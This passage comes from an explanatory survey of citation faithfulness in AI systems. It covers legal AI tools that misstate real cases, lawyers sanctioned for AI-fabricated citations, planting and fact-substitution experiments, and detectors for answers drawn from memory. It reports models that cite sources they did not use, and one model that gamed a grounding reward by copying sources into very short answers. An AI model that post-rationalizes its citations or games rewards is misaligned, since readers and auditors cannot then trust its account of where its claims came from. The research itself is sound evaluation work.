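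The hallucination rate counts both false answers and misgrounded ones, so it doesn't equal one minus citation precision. But in many of the false answers, the tool cited a real case and got its contents wrong, so the source didn't support the claim. Westlaw reported the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as the opposite of what it was. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the Missouri Supreme Court decision that struck it down. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, Westlaw attributed the defendant's position to the judge, who was only reporting it.

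Magesh and colleagues think these errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader who checks only whether the case exists will miss them. LexisNexis's claim about its links was true roughly in the narrow sense that the linked cases exist.

An entailment check wouldn't reliably catch them either. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. It cited a real decision that described the old test and had not itself been overturned. The cited passage may well imply the answer, in which case the check would count the citation as correct. A reader can spot the error only by knowing that a higher court later changed the law, which the passage can't show. This is partly why Magesh and colleagues graded by hand.

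Their percentages may not hold for today's products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since released newer tools, and that both disputed the results. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose hard questions, and don't present their rates as an estimate for everyday use. But the companies' objections would be more convincing if they had published comparable tests.

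The same kind of error has occurred with a tool newer than the 2024 products. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit considered a brief that a defense lawyer had drafted with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Every authority they flagged was real, but three quotations in the brief appeared in none of them. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. The lawyer accepted that the AI had produced the errors and that he had failed to check them. The court refused to pay him for the appeal and replaced him. One brief can't show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes, but it shows that a large legal database doesn't rule them out.

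Newer systems can search for cases and draft a whole brief. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which some models searched a public case database. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or made concessions that their client didn't need to make. Checking whether a cited source supports a claim could miss the first kind of error and would not cover the second.

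### Why courts catch bad citations

The best-known errors in legal work are citations to cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion and cited at least six decisions it had invented. When their opponents and the judge challenged them, they submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

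Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by November 23, 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks says more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

New cases in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, though some decisions probably reach the database late. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. That's plausible, but the count can't show whether errors of every kind are falling. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few unconfirmed cases, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.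 A misreading of a real case is easier to miss than an invented case.

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff caught fabricated quotations and misdescribed cases in a brief by the government's lawyer. He was suing over a change to drug coverage in the military's health program, and the brief opposed his request to add documents to the record. He pointed out the errors in his reply.

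The court looked up the cases and agreed. The brief attributed the phrase "mere allegations" to an appeals court opinion that doesn't contain it, and cited page 296 of another opinion that ends on page 295. The lawyer at first called the errors clerical, but eventually said under oath that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The court publicly reprimanded him, and he lost his job. The court still considered the brief's underlying legal arguments valid. Like the uncited sentence about Marin County, they were sound claims that lacked the support a reader needed.

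Three features of court work made that possible. The opinions were public, so anybody could search them for the quotations. The plaintiff had a strong reason to look, since discrediting the brief helped his case. And a named lawyer had filed the brief and had to answer for it. Courts have reinforced that responsibility. The Fifth Circuit (2026) made a lawyer pay $2,500 for an unverified AI-drafted brief and for not being forthcoming about it afterwards. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they cite them accurately.

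Even in court, some checks take much less work than others. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that Hicks writes for, offers software that catches invented cases by comparing citations with more than 18 million in its database. Developers can run it on every citation in a brief at once. But somebody still has to read a real case carefully to find out whether it supports the point, and use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision, to find out whether it is still good law. Magesh and colleagues note that a lawyer who does all this for every statement loses much of the time that the legal research tool was supposed to save.

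Most people who use search assistants have no opponent to check citations for them, and they do little checking themselves. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A citation makes checking possible, but the low error rate that users hope for depends on somebody doing it.

### Whether the tool relied on the source

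Courts can do all of this without finding out where a sentence came from. In *Fivehouse*, the court held the lawyer responsible for his authorities "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief". That rule is sensible for discipline, but it lets a judge close the matter without the evidence an auditor would want.

*THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in *State v. Smith*, a December 2026 case, Nebraska's supreme court found two fictitious cases cited in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases didn't exist and couldn't explain them, but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court struck the citations and referred her for discipline without determining how they got into the brief. A commercial tracker of AI failures still listed the case, with generative AI as the system responsible.

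When a citation is correct, it is even harder to tell where the answer came from, as with the height of the Eiffel Tower. Neither a lawyer's reading of *Obergefell* nor an entailment check can show whether the tool answered from the opinion or from memory.

Liu and colleagues found that supported sentences often followed the wording of the cited page. If an unusual phrase appears in both the answer and the page, that is some evidence that the model took it from there. The evidence is weaker if the source is a famous court opinion, because other websites quote it and the model may have seen it many times in training.

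The legal tools gave better evidence because they displayed the documents they had retrieved, though not the exact passages that went to the model. Magesh and colleagues compared those documents with the answers and noticed that Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that Westlaw wrote the text first, added citations in a second pass, and left out citations to any case that its own citator had flagged as bad law. They couldn't confirm this from outside.

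In one answer, Westlaw correctly described and cited a doctrine that lets certain courts settle related legal issues in the same case, but then added an exception with no citation. The exception's wording appeared in a Missouri decision among the search results below the answer, and the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on exactly this point. If Magesh and colleagues are right, the software kept this decision out of the citations even though it shaped the sentence more clearly than any other document did. A check of whether sources support claims would show only that the sentence had no source.

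## Copying words into another source: the experiments that move a citation

Finding out whether a model used a source it cites usually takes an experiment. Wallat and colleagues based theirs on the suspicion that some citations are unfaithful because the model answers from memory and then cites a passage that happens to share words with the answer. For example, a model might correctly name Berlin as the capital of Germany and cite a page about Berlin's nightlife just because the page contains the word "Berlin". If shared words lead the model to cite a passage, then copying a few words of the answer into another passage should move the citation there.

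### The planting test

The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a question and a set of passages, and get an answer with citations.
2. Copy a few words from a cited statement into a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. Ask the same question again, with the altered passage in place.
4. See whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

In one example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon in which Batman tells Robin to watch for the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model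 gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still there and still supported that answer.

Nobody plants words in sources in ordinary use, but search results often share names and phrases with an answer without containing the fact it states. If four stray words can make a model cite a different source, this kind of overlap might too.

### The 57 percent figure

The best-known result comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper that defined faithful citation. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents, on 1,444 real user questions, giving it five short Wikipedia passages for each.

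They planted words in three kinds of passage:

| Passage that received the words | Tests | Tests where the original statement reappeared | Tests where the model cited the altered passage for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited, but for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages leave out the tests in which the model's second answer no longer contained the original statement. If all 702 tests are counted, the 57 percent becomes 39 percent.

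Wallat and colleagues summarize the result as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness. The figure is the share of planted passages that Command R+ cited, not the share of its original citations that were unfaithful. The model cited an average of three passages per statement, so it could add a planted passage without dropping the others. When they asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. After they planted his name in a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, it cited that passage as well as 1 and 2. The new citation is plainly bad, but the model may well have taken the name from passage 1 or 2 both times.

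### Why the test needs a control

A model might cite the altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore run the test a second time without the planted words, and subtract:

attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is how often the model cites the passage with the words in it, and the second is how often it cites the passage without them.

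Some of their own results show how badly a test can go wrong without this. Suppose a model writes a two-sentence answer, citing passage 2 for the first sentence and passage 3 for the second. A researcher copies words from the first sentence into passage 3, reruns the model, and checks whether the new answer cites passage 3 anywhere. It usually will, because the model was already citing passage 3 for the second sentence.

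When Khan and Bhuyan counted citations in this loose way, Qwen cited the altered passage in 79 to 90 percent of tests, depending on the dataset. Without any planted words the rate was 100 percent, because they had chosen passages that the model already cited. The high rates are therefore not evidence of post-rationalization. On one dataset, planting words lowered the citation rate from 100 percent (69/69) to 84.1 percent (58/69), a drop of 15.9 percentage points.

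They got a sensible answer, an effect of 11 to 20 points, when they counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, although only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also matched citations to particular statements, so their 55 percent doesn't have this flaw.

The control rate is zero by design for passages that the model had not cited. Khan and Bhuyan had the model always pick its most probable next token, so the same input produces the same output. Removing the planted words restores the original input, so the model gives its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. They had to measure the control rate for passages from unrelated questions, because swapping in such a passage changes the input even without planted words. The model cited the swapped-in passage in 17 of 7,625 control runs.

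### Results for a small model, and for agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen with three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen weights using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and software rewards it when its final answer matches a reference answer. All four models got the same prompt and the same five passages for each question.

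The table gives the share of cited sentences for which planting moved the citation to a passage that the model had not cited:

| | Natural Questions (%) | QAMPARI (%) | HAGRID (%) | RAGTruth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text. Khan and Bhuyan describe Qwen's rate on the Wikipedia datasets as roughly one sentence in seven, but pooling the three gives 145 of 1,123 sentences, which is closer to one in eight. They don't know why the rate on RAGTruth is so much lower, but the difference means nobody should quote a rate from one dataset as a fixed property of a model.

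These rates are far below Wallat and colleagues' 57 percent, partly because Khan and Bhuyan's test was harder to fail. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original source rather than be cited alongside it. They also kept the tests in which the model reworded its answer. The models differ too, so the gap is weak evidence that Qwen cites more faithfully than Command R+.

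None of the three agents clearly improved on Qwen. Search-R1 and ReSearch did slightly better on some datasets and slightly worse on others, but these differences could be due to chance. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, though the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points. This makes sense because the training gives an agent that finds the right answer the same reward whether or not it cites the right passage.

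The study could have missed a modest improvement. Khan and Bhuyan calculate that it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points, which on Natural Questions would mean cutting Qwen's rate in half. A fall from 14 to 11 percent could easily have gone undetected. On RAGTruth, a 7-point improvement was impossible because the starting rate was only 2.9 percent, but the estimates there are also more precise. For Search-R1, the 95 percent confidence interval on that dataset includes improvements of at most half a point.

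The agents' developers had trained them to run several searches before answering, but Khan and Bhuyan turned searching off so that every model saw the same evidence. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for Qwen. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own passages. The study also had no comparison model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward.

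### What attracts a citation

Word matching is only part of the explanation. In both studies, planted words attracted more citations in a passage on a related topic than in an unrelated one. The figures were 57 and 12 percent for Command R+, and 14.0 and 10.8 percent for Qwen on Natural Questions. The cartoon summary, for example, already mentioned Batman and the Joker before Heath Ledger was added.

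Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, found something similar without planting an answer. They gave six language models two sources at a time, changed one feature of a source, and recorded which source the model cited first. Across 252,000 trials, the biggest influences were the source's relevance to the topic and its position in the list.

van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the experiment that the first section described. In the relevant run the model might read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" before a question about Uganda's capital, and in the irrelevant run a sentence of the same form about something else. They score each activation that they copy between the runs by how far it restores the model's preference for an opening bracket:

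score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the preference for a bracket is +4 in the relevant run and −2 in the irrelevant run, and copying an activation raises the preference in the irrelevant run to +1. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5, so copying the activation restores half of the difference.

The process starts at the first layer, where the model processes "Uganda" in the document and passes the result to "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet swapping the activation at that one word can turn the citation on or off. This activation seems to indicate that the document mentions Uganda. Components in the middle layers then add to the signal or block it. Disrupting just one of them removed more than 60 percent of the citing behavior, while restoring a single component usually brought back only 10 to 30 percent. A citation therefore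 seems to need several conditions at once.

van Dort and Heuss could also change the citations while leaving the answers almost untouched. When they amplified the relevant components by 20 percent, the model added over 90 percent of the citations it had previously missed, with a negligible effect on whether its answers were correct. When they weakened a smaller set of components by 40 percent, 9 of 13 unwanted citations disappeared. This strengthens their case that the two processes are partly separate.

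The evidence that the model cites by matching names is weaker, because van Dort and Heuss chose irrelevant documents that had the same sentence structure but were about different subjects. Comparing names was therefore enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't give its capital. If the model cited that too, the match would clearly be shallow. The experiment also used only one document at a time, so it tests whether a model cites but not which of five passages it picks.

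### Whether a moved citation proves the original was unused

Khan and Bhuyan argue that if copying a few words into another source can move a citation there, the citation was never evidence of where the answer came from. This is a reasonable warning about citations in general, but a moved citation doesn't prove that the model ignored the original source.

Planting words in a passage also changes what it says, which makes the results harder to interpret. The cartoon summary ended with "Heath Ledger plays the" after a scene about the Joker, which at least hints that Ledger plays the Joker. Khan and Bhuyan had told the model to answer using only the passages and to cite exactly one per sentence, so a model that cites passage 4 could be following those instructions, if clumsily. They acknowledge this possibility but haven't checked by hand how often it applies.

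Wallat and colleagues tested whether their altered passages contained enough information to produce the answer. When Command R+ had cited an altered passage, they reran the question with that passage alone. The model reproduced the original statement in 14 to 21 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 43 percent when given passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most altered passages did not contain the claim, which is probably right. But they had expected almost no recoveries from the altered passages and far more from the cited ones. The model may have produced some of the answers from memory or taken the planted name as a hint, and this test can't distinguish the two.

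Researchers could vary the experiment by planting the same words in a sentence that denies the claim, such as "It is not true that Heath Ledger plays the Joker." Because that sentence contradicts the claim, word matching would be a better explanation than understanding if the citation still moved.

The other difficulty is that, even if word matching fully explained the move, the test could flag a model whose original citation was faithful. Suppose the model reads Ledger's name in passage 1, writes the answer, and then picks a citation by matching words. In the first run, the best match is passage 1, and citing it is faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition because the passage supports the answer and influenced it. In the second run, the model again takes the answer from passage 1, but the best match is now passage 4, so the citation is wrong.

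The test can also miss post-rationalization. A model that already knew who played the Joker might cite passage 1 in both runs because that passage shares more words with the answer than passage 4 does. The citation would be unfaithful even though it didn't move. So the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower than Qwen's 14 percent on Natural Questions.

The planting test is better understood as a measure of how fragile citations are. If irrelevant words often move a model's citations, an auditor shouldn't treat a citation from that model as evidence of use, even when it points to the right passage. To find out whether the model used passage 1, she would have to alter passage 1 itself, for example by changing the fact in it, as Abbas and colleagues do.

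### Evidence from a 2026 frontier model

Nobody seems to have published a planting test on any of the leading models of 2026. A tester has to control the passages, which is difficult with a search assistant that fetches its own. The test doesn't require access to a model's internals, and cost is probably not the obstacle, since Khan and Bhuyan ran theirs on free computers.

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-5.4 search the web and recorded everything it retrieved. They then replayed the search with one source altered and had the model write only the final answer again. Each altered source had a competitor from the same search that supported the same fact, so the model could legitimately cite either.

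Selvam and Ghosh rewrote the altered source in two ways, once as ordinary paragraphs and once with headings and lists, and kept the facts the same. The version with headings and lists received about 0.5 more citations per answer (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). In one case, two pages gave the same rule about how long a passport must remain valid. The model never cited one of them when it was in paragraphs, but cited it three or four times per answer when it had headings and lists. They couldn't establish that layout affects whether a source gets cited at all. The rewriting also changed some wording, so layout may not be the only cause of the difference.

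This shows that the way a source presents its facts can affect how often a frontier model cites it. It doesn't show whether the model relied on the source, and Selvam and Ghosh don't claim it does. It also gives no reason to assume GPT-5.4 would fail the planting test as often as Qwen did.

Their results do show that such a test would need to run each question several times with and without the planted words. When they regenerated answers from identical inputs, whether a given source was cited changed 15 percent of the time. For Qwen, the control rate for an uncited passage was zero by design, but in this test it would not be. Without repeated runs, researchers could mistake ordinary variation for an effect.

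### Training that rewards faithful citation

If rewarding correct answers doesn't improve citations, developers could reward the citations themselves. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test during training and penalizing the model each time a citation follows the planted words, but they haven't tried it. Because they always plant the words at the end of a passage, a model might learn to ignore stray fragments there and still cite sources it didn't use.

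Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward something closer to use. Their software measures how the probability of a statement changes when it removes the cited sentences from the input, and again when it keeps only those sentences. Write r for the statement, C for the full context and E for the cited sentences. The two measures are:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

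hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop is large if the model needed the cited sentences to write the statement, and the hold is high if they are enough on their own. The reward is the sum of the two, in which log p(r | C) cancels:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

If the model states an obscure fact with probability 0.6 when given only the cited sentences and 0.01 when given everything else, the reward is log(0.6/0.01), or about 4.1. For Heath Ledger's role, which a model may have learned in training, the second probability might be 0.5. The reward would then be only about 0.2, even though the citation is correct.

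Chuang and colleagues generated several possible citations for each statement, used the reward to pick the best, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer it. The model's average score for citation quality rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when it also chose among several candidates when answering. But GPT-4o assigned those scores by judging whether the cited text supported the statement, while the reward measures whether the model used that text. Whether these citations would pass a planting test is unknown.

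Other projects reward citations more loosely. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for training research agents, included a citation reward, and its developers tested removing it for the later part of training. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. Those benchmarks measure overall performance, so the reward may still have affected the citations. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) proposes rewarding search agents for grounding their facts in evidence as well as for the final answer, because rewards for answers alone miss shortcuts and hallucinations. Such a reward checks whether the evidence supports the facts, so an agent could still earn it with a citation it added afterwards.

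Rewards of this kind can also make a model much less useful. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), researchers rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for writing answers that its sources supported. The model scored 98.9, nearly the maximum reward, largely by copying sentences from the sources and writing very little. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and its score for containing the expected answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Copying isn't necessarily bad for an audit, since a long passage that matches a source word for word probably came from it. But the loss of usefulness gives developers a reason to weaken the reward.

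None of these rewards gives a model a good way to report that it answered from memory. Wallat and colleagues suggest adding "model memory" to the sources it can cite. Chuang and colleagues' measurements might help train a model to cite its memory, because a low reward for every passage suggests that the model didn't need any of them. But low rewards could also mean that two passages contained the same fact, so that removing either one made little difference. To tell these cases apart, the software would have to remove all the passages together and check whether the answer changed.

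## Changing the facts in a source: the experiments that expose answers from memory

If a passage and a model's memory contain the same fact, the answer may stay the same when a researcher removes the passage. Changing the fact in the passage is more informative, because the passage and the memory then lead to different answers. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) introduced tests that do this by swapping one name for another. Abbas and colleagues apply the idea to answers with citations by swapping numbers, mostly years, a method they call *counterfactual value substitution*. Unlike the planting test, which adds words to a source to see whether the citation moves, this method checks whether the answer changes when the fact in the source does.

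### How the substitution works

The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a question and five retrieved passages, and get an answer with citations.
2. Find a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. Skip the case if the question contains it too.
3. Replace that number throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one. By default, a year moves by 18 to 40 years.
4. Ask the same question again, and see which number the model gives.

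One of the questions was when Apple made the first iPhone. The true year is 2007, and the edited passages gave 1967. The second answer could have turned out in five ways:

| Second answer | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| "The first iPhone came out in 1967 [2]." | The year came from the passages |
| "The first iPhone came out in 2007 [2]." | The year came from memory |
| "The passages give 1967, but this looks like an error, since the iPhone came out in 2007." | The model repeated the passages' year and objected to it |
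| "The first iPhone came out in 1967 or 2007." | Undetermined |
| "The first iPhone came out some years ago." | Undetermined |

Qwen2.5-7B, the small model from the planting test, answered June 29, 1967, which is an answer of the first kind. The year is absurd, but the passages supplied it, so the citation is faithful for the year. That label doesn't extend to the day, because June 29 is the real release day and the model could have taken it from the passages or from memory.

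The same model was asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit* and was given passages edited to date the film to 1952. It wrote 1977, the true year, and cited three of those passages.

### How often the number came from memory

Abbas and colleagues ran 800 factual questions on each of six models:

| | Numbers from memory | Of those, how many had a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 1 of 6 |
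| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 66 of 70 |

The number after each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, probably because larger models have memorized more facts, but the differences between the 3B, 7B and 14B models could be due to chance. Factors other than size also affect the rate, since Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory about twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size.

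The four models larger than 1.5B parameters attached a citation to 89 to 100 percent of their claims from memory and 93 to 98 percent of their claims from the passages. A citation is therefore almost no help in telling whether the model used a passage.

These rates are well below the 57 percent from Wallat and colleagues' planting test, but the two tests measure different failures. If a model takes its answer from passage 1 and then cites passage 4, the planting test may detect the mismatch, but the substitution test does not measure it.

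The rates also depend on how far the false year is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved years by only two to five, Qwen2.5-7B gave the original year 4.6 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 8.5 percent. When they moved years by 120 to 200, the rates were 16.3 and 17.6 percent. They didn't test the other four models at these distances. The 7B model's rate also rose from 5.4 percent with no worked examples of cited answers in the prompt to 12.6 percent with four.

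A model behaves sensibly if it refuses to date the iPhone to 1807 when an altered source gives that year. Abbas and colleagues accept that their rate is better described as "resistance to contradicting evidence". The smallest edits are the best guide to ordinary use, since a reader could easily believe a date that is three years off.

In 140 tests, about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the number in the passages, stated the one it had memorized and objected to the source. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it repeated the false year, 2029, and remarked that the dates seemed "unusually high". The smaller models almost never objected (the 7B model did so once and Llama five times).

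The table counts these answers as coming from the passages. Without them, the 14B model's rate would be 56 of 280, or 20 percent. Three graduate students judged 120 of this model's answers and mostly attributed the ones with objections to memory. Their majority verdict disagreed with the automatic label in 20 cases, and in 15 of those the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. Neither label fits these answers well, because an answer that contains both numbers must have drawn on both the passage and memory.

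None of the six models is close to the frontier. The trend with size suggests that larger models would rely on memory more, but they might also object to most of the edits, which would be much more useful to a reader than citing the passage without comment. Anyone who controls the passages could test this without access to the model's internals. However, the substitution only works on answers that contain a suitable number to change. About 70 percent of the answers to these factual questions did, compared with roughly a fifth of answers in two other datasets, one of long explanations and one of lists.

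### The mistake in the passage titles

The rates were roughly twice as high in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the software replaced numbers in the body of each passage but not in its title. For example, a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might have given the year as 2029 in its body. A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but the software would have counted the answer as coming from memory.

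Abbas and colleagues discovered this by having people label answers without seeing the automatic labels. The human and automatic labels disagreed in 18 of 97 cases, and 15 of those disagreements had this cause. The original number was still visible in a title or the question for 31 to 95 percent of the supposed answers from memory, depending on the condition. After the correction, the rate of answers from memory fell from 18.7 to 8.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3 to 15.7 percent for Llama. On the dataset of lists, it fell from 16.2 to 2.4 percent.

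Before the correction, the rates were between 12 and 22 percent on every dataset, which Abbas and colleagues first took for a stable finding. Earlier studies that swapped facts in passages could contain the same mistake, so their rates are somewhat suspect unless the researchers edited every place where the fact appeared.

### Detecting answers from memory without rerunning them

Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of detecting answers from memory without editing the passages and asking again, treating the substitution test's labels as correct. They report each method's *AUROC*, which here is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen claim from memory a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For example, suppose two claims from memory score 0.9 and 0.4, and three from the passages score 0.7, 0.3 and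 0.2. The claim from memory scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Entailment checks did no better than guessing. Four checkers, each run on all six models' answers, averaged 0.53. Abbas and colleagues give the same explanation as in the first section, that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the check approves it.

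That explanation is right for ordinary use, but the experiment doesn't really test it. The checkers read the edited passages, which contradicted every claim from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number in none of the 35 cases from memory, compared with 96.5 percent of cited claims drawn from the passages. An accurate checker should have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the main checker rated the claims from memory as slightly better supported on average. It may have responded to the shared topic and missed the changed year. A better checker would do well in this experiment but still fail to tell the two kinds of claim apart on unedited passages, because those passages support both.

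Context-attribution methods measure how much each part of the input influenced a statement. The simplest, *leave-one-out*, removes one passage at a time and measures how far the probability of the original statement falls. With five passages, this takes five extra runs of the model. If two passages contain the same fact, both can look unimportant, because the model can still use one when the other is removed.

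Tests of such methods can hide this weakness. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark whose builders located the source of each answer by masking parts of a page. They kept 68 percent of the questions whose answer appeared once on the page, but only 37 percent of those whose answer appeared more than once.

ContextCite, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes random combinations of sources instead. For each combination, it computes the probability p that the model would give its original response, and then fits a simple formula to the results:

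log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each v is 1 if that source was kept and 0 if it was removed. The weights, w, are the attribution scores, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 combinations were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would need 98 runs. Some combinations leave out both copies of a repeated fact, so ContextCite can detect repetition that leave-one-out misses. But if the model also has the fact in memory, the response stays likely whatever ContextCite removes, and every weight is close to zero.

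The method that worked best compares the model's predictions with all the passages and with none. In its simplest form:

contrast = log p(number | passages) − log p(number | no passages)

If a model gives 2007 a probability of 0.90 without any passages and 0.95 with them, the contrast is log(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05. If the probability of an obscure date rises from 0.02 to 0.90, the contrast is about 3.8. A low contrast suggests that the model answered from memory. Abbas and colleagues prefer a version that measures how much the passages change the model's uncertainty at the position of the number. *ConSens* (2025) makes a similar comparison over the whole answer, which weakens the signal because only one or two words in a sentence carry the disputed fact.

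| | AUROC, average of six models | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast at the disputed number | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| ConSens | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Entailment check | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| ContextCite | not tested | 0.51 |

The older methods were not designed for this task, and Abbas and colleagues ran their own versions of all the attribution methods except ContextCite. The Qwen2.5-7B column is also based on only 35 claims from memory, so the order of the bottom three rows could easily differ in another sample.

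The 0.79 also overstates how well the method would work in ordinary use, because the software was told which number was in dispute. In ordinary use, a tool would have to score every number in the answer. When Abbas and colleagues tried that with Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### What share of the alarms would be right

Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 8 percent of claims come from memory, about the rate for Qwen2.5-7B. A detector with an AUROC near 0.79 might plausibly catch 60 percent of them and wrongly flag 20 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 claims:

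- 80 come from memory, and the detector flags 48 of them
- 920 come from the passages, and the detector flags 184 of them

Only 48 of the 232 alarms are right, or about 21 percent. In general:

share of alarms that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of claims that come from memory, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of the other claims that it wrongly flags. If half of all claims came from memory, 75 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. If only 8 percent did, a stricter setting that caught 45 percent of them and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the other claims would be correct in only 28 percent of its flags.

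Abbas and colleagues tested whether flagging would make citations more accurate about where claims came from. A correct flag removes a false impression about a claim's origin, while a wrong one casts doubt on a sound citation. If the false impression and the unwarranted doubt are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right. No model's flags reached that level. The highest share was 45 percent, for Qwen2.5-14B, where about one in five of the scored claims came from memory.

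Missing a claim made from memory is probably worse than a wrong flag, which only sends a reader to check a citation that turns out to be fine. If it is c times as bad, flagging is worthwhile when more than 1/(1 + c) of flags are correct. That threshold is 25 percent at three to one and about 17 percent at five to one, so the detector in the example above would be worth using at five to one but not at three to one. Abbas and colleagues' largest gain was a 46 percent reduction in weighted errors, on Qwen2.5-14B at five to one, and it required flagging 35 percent of all claims.

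An auditor checking only a few claims can run the substitution directly instead of using a detector. This takes one extra answer per claim, provided she still has the model, settings and passages that produced the original answer.

### When the passage and the memory agree

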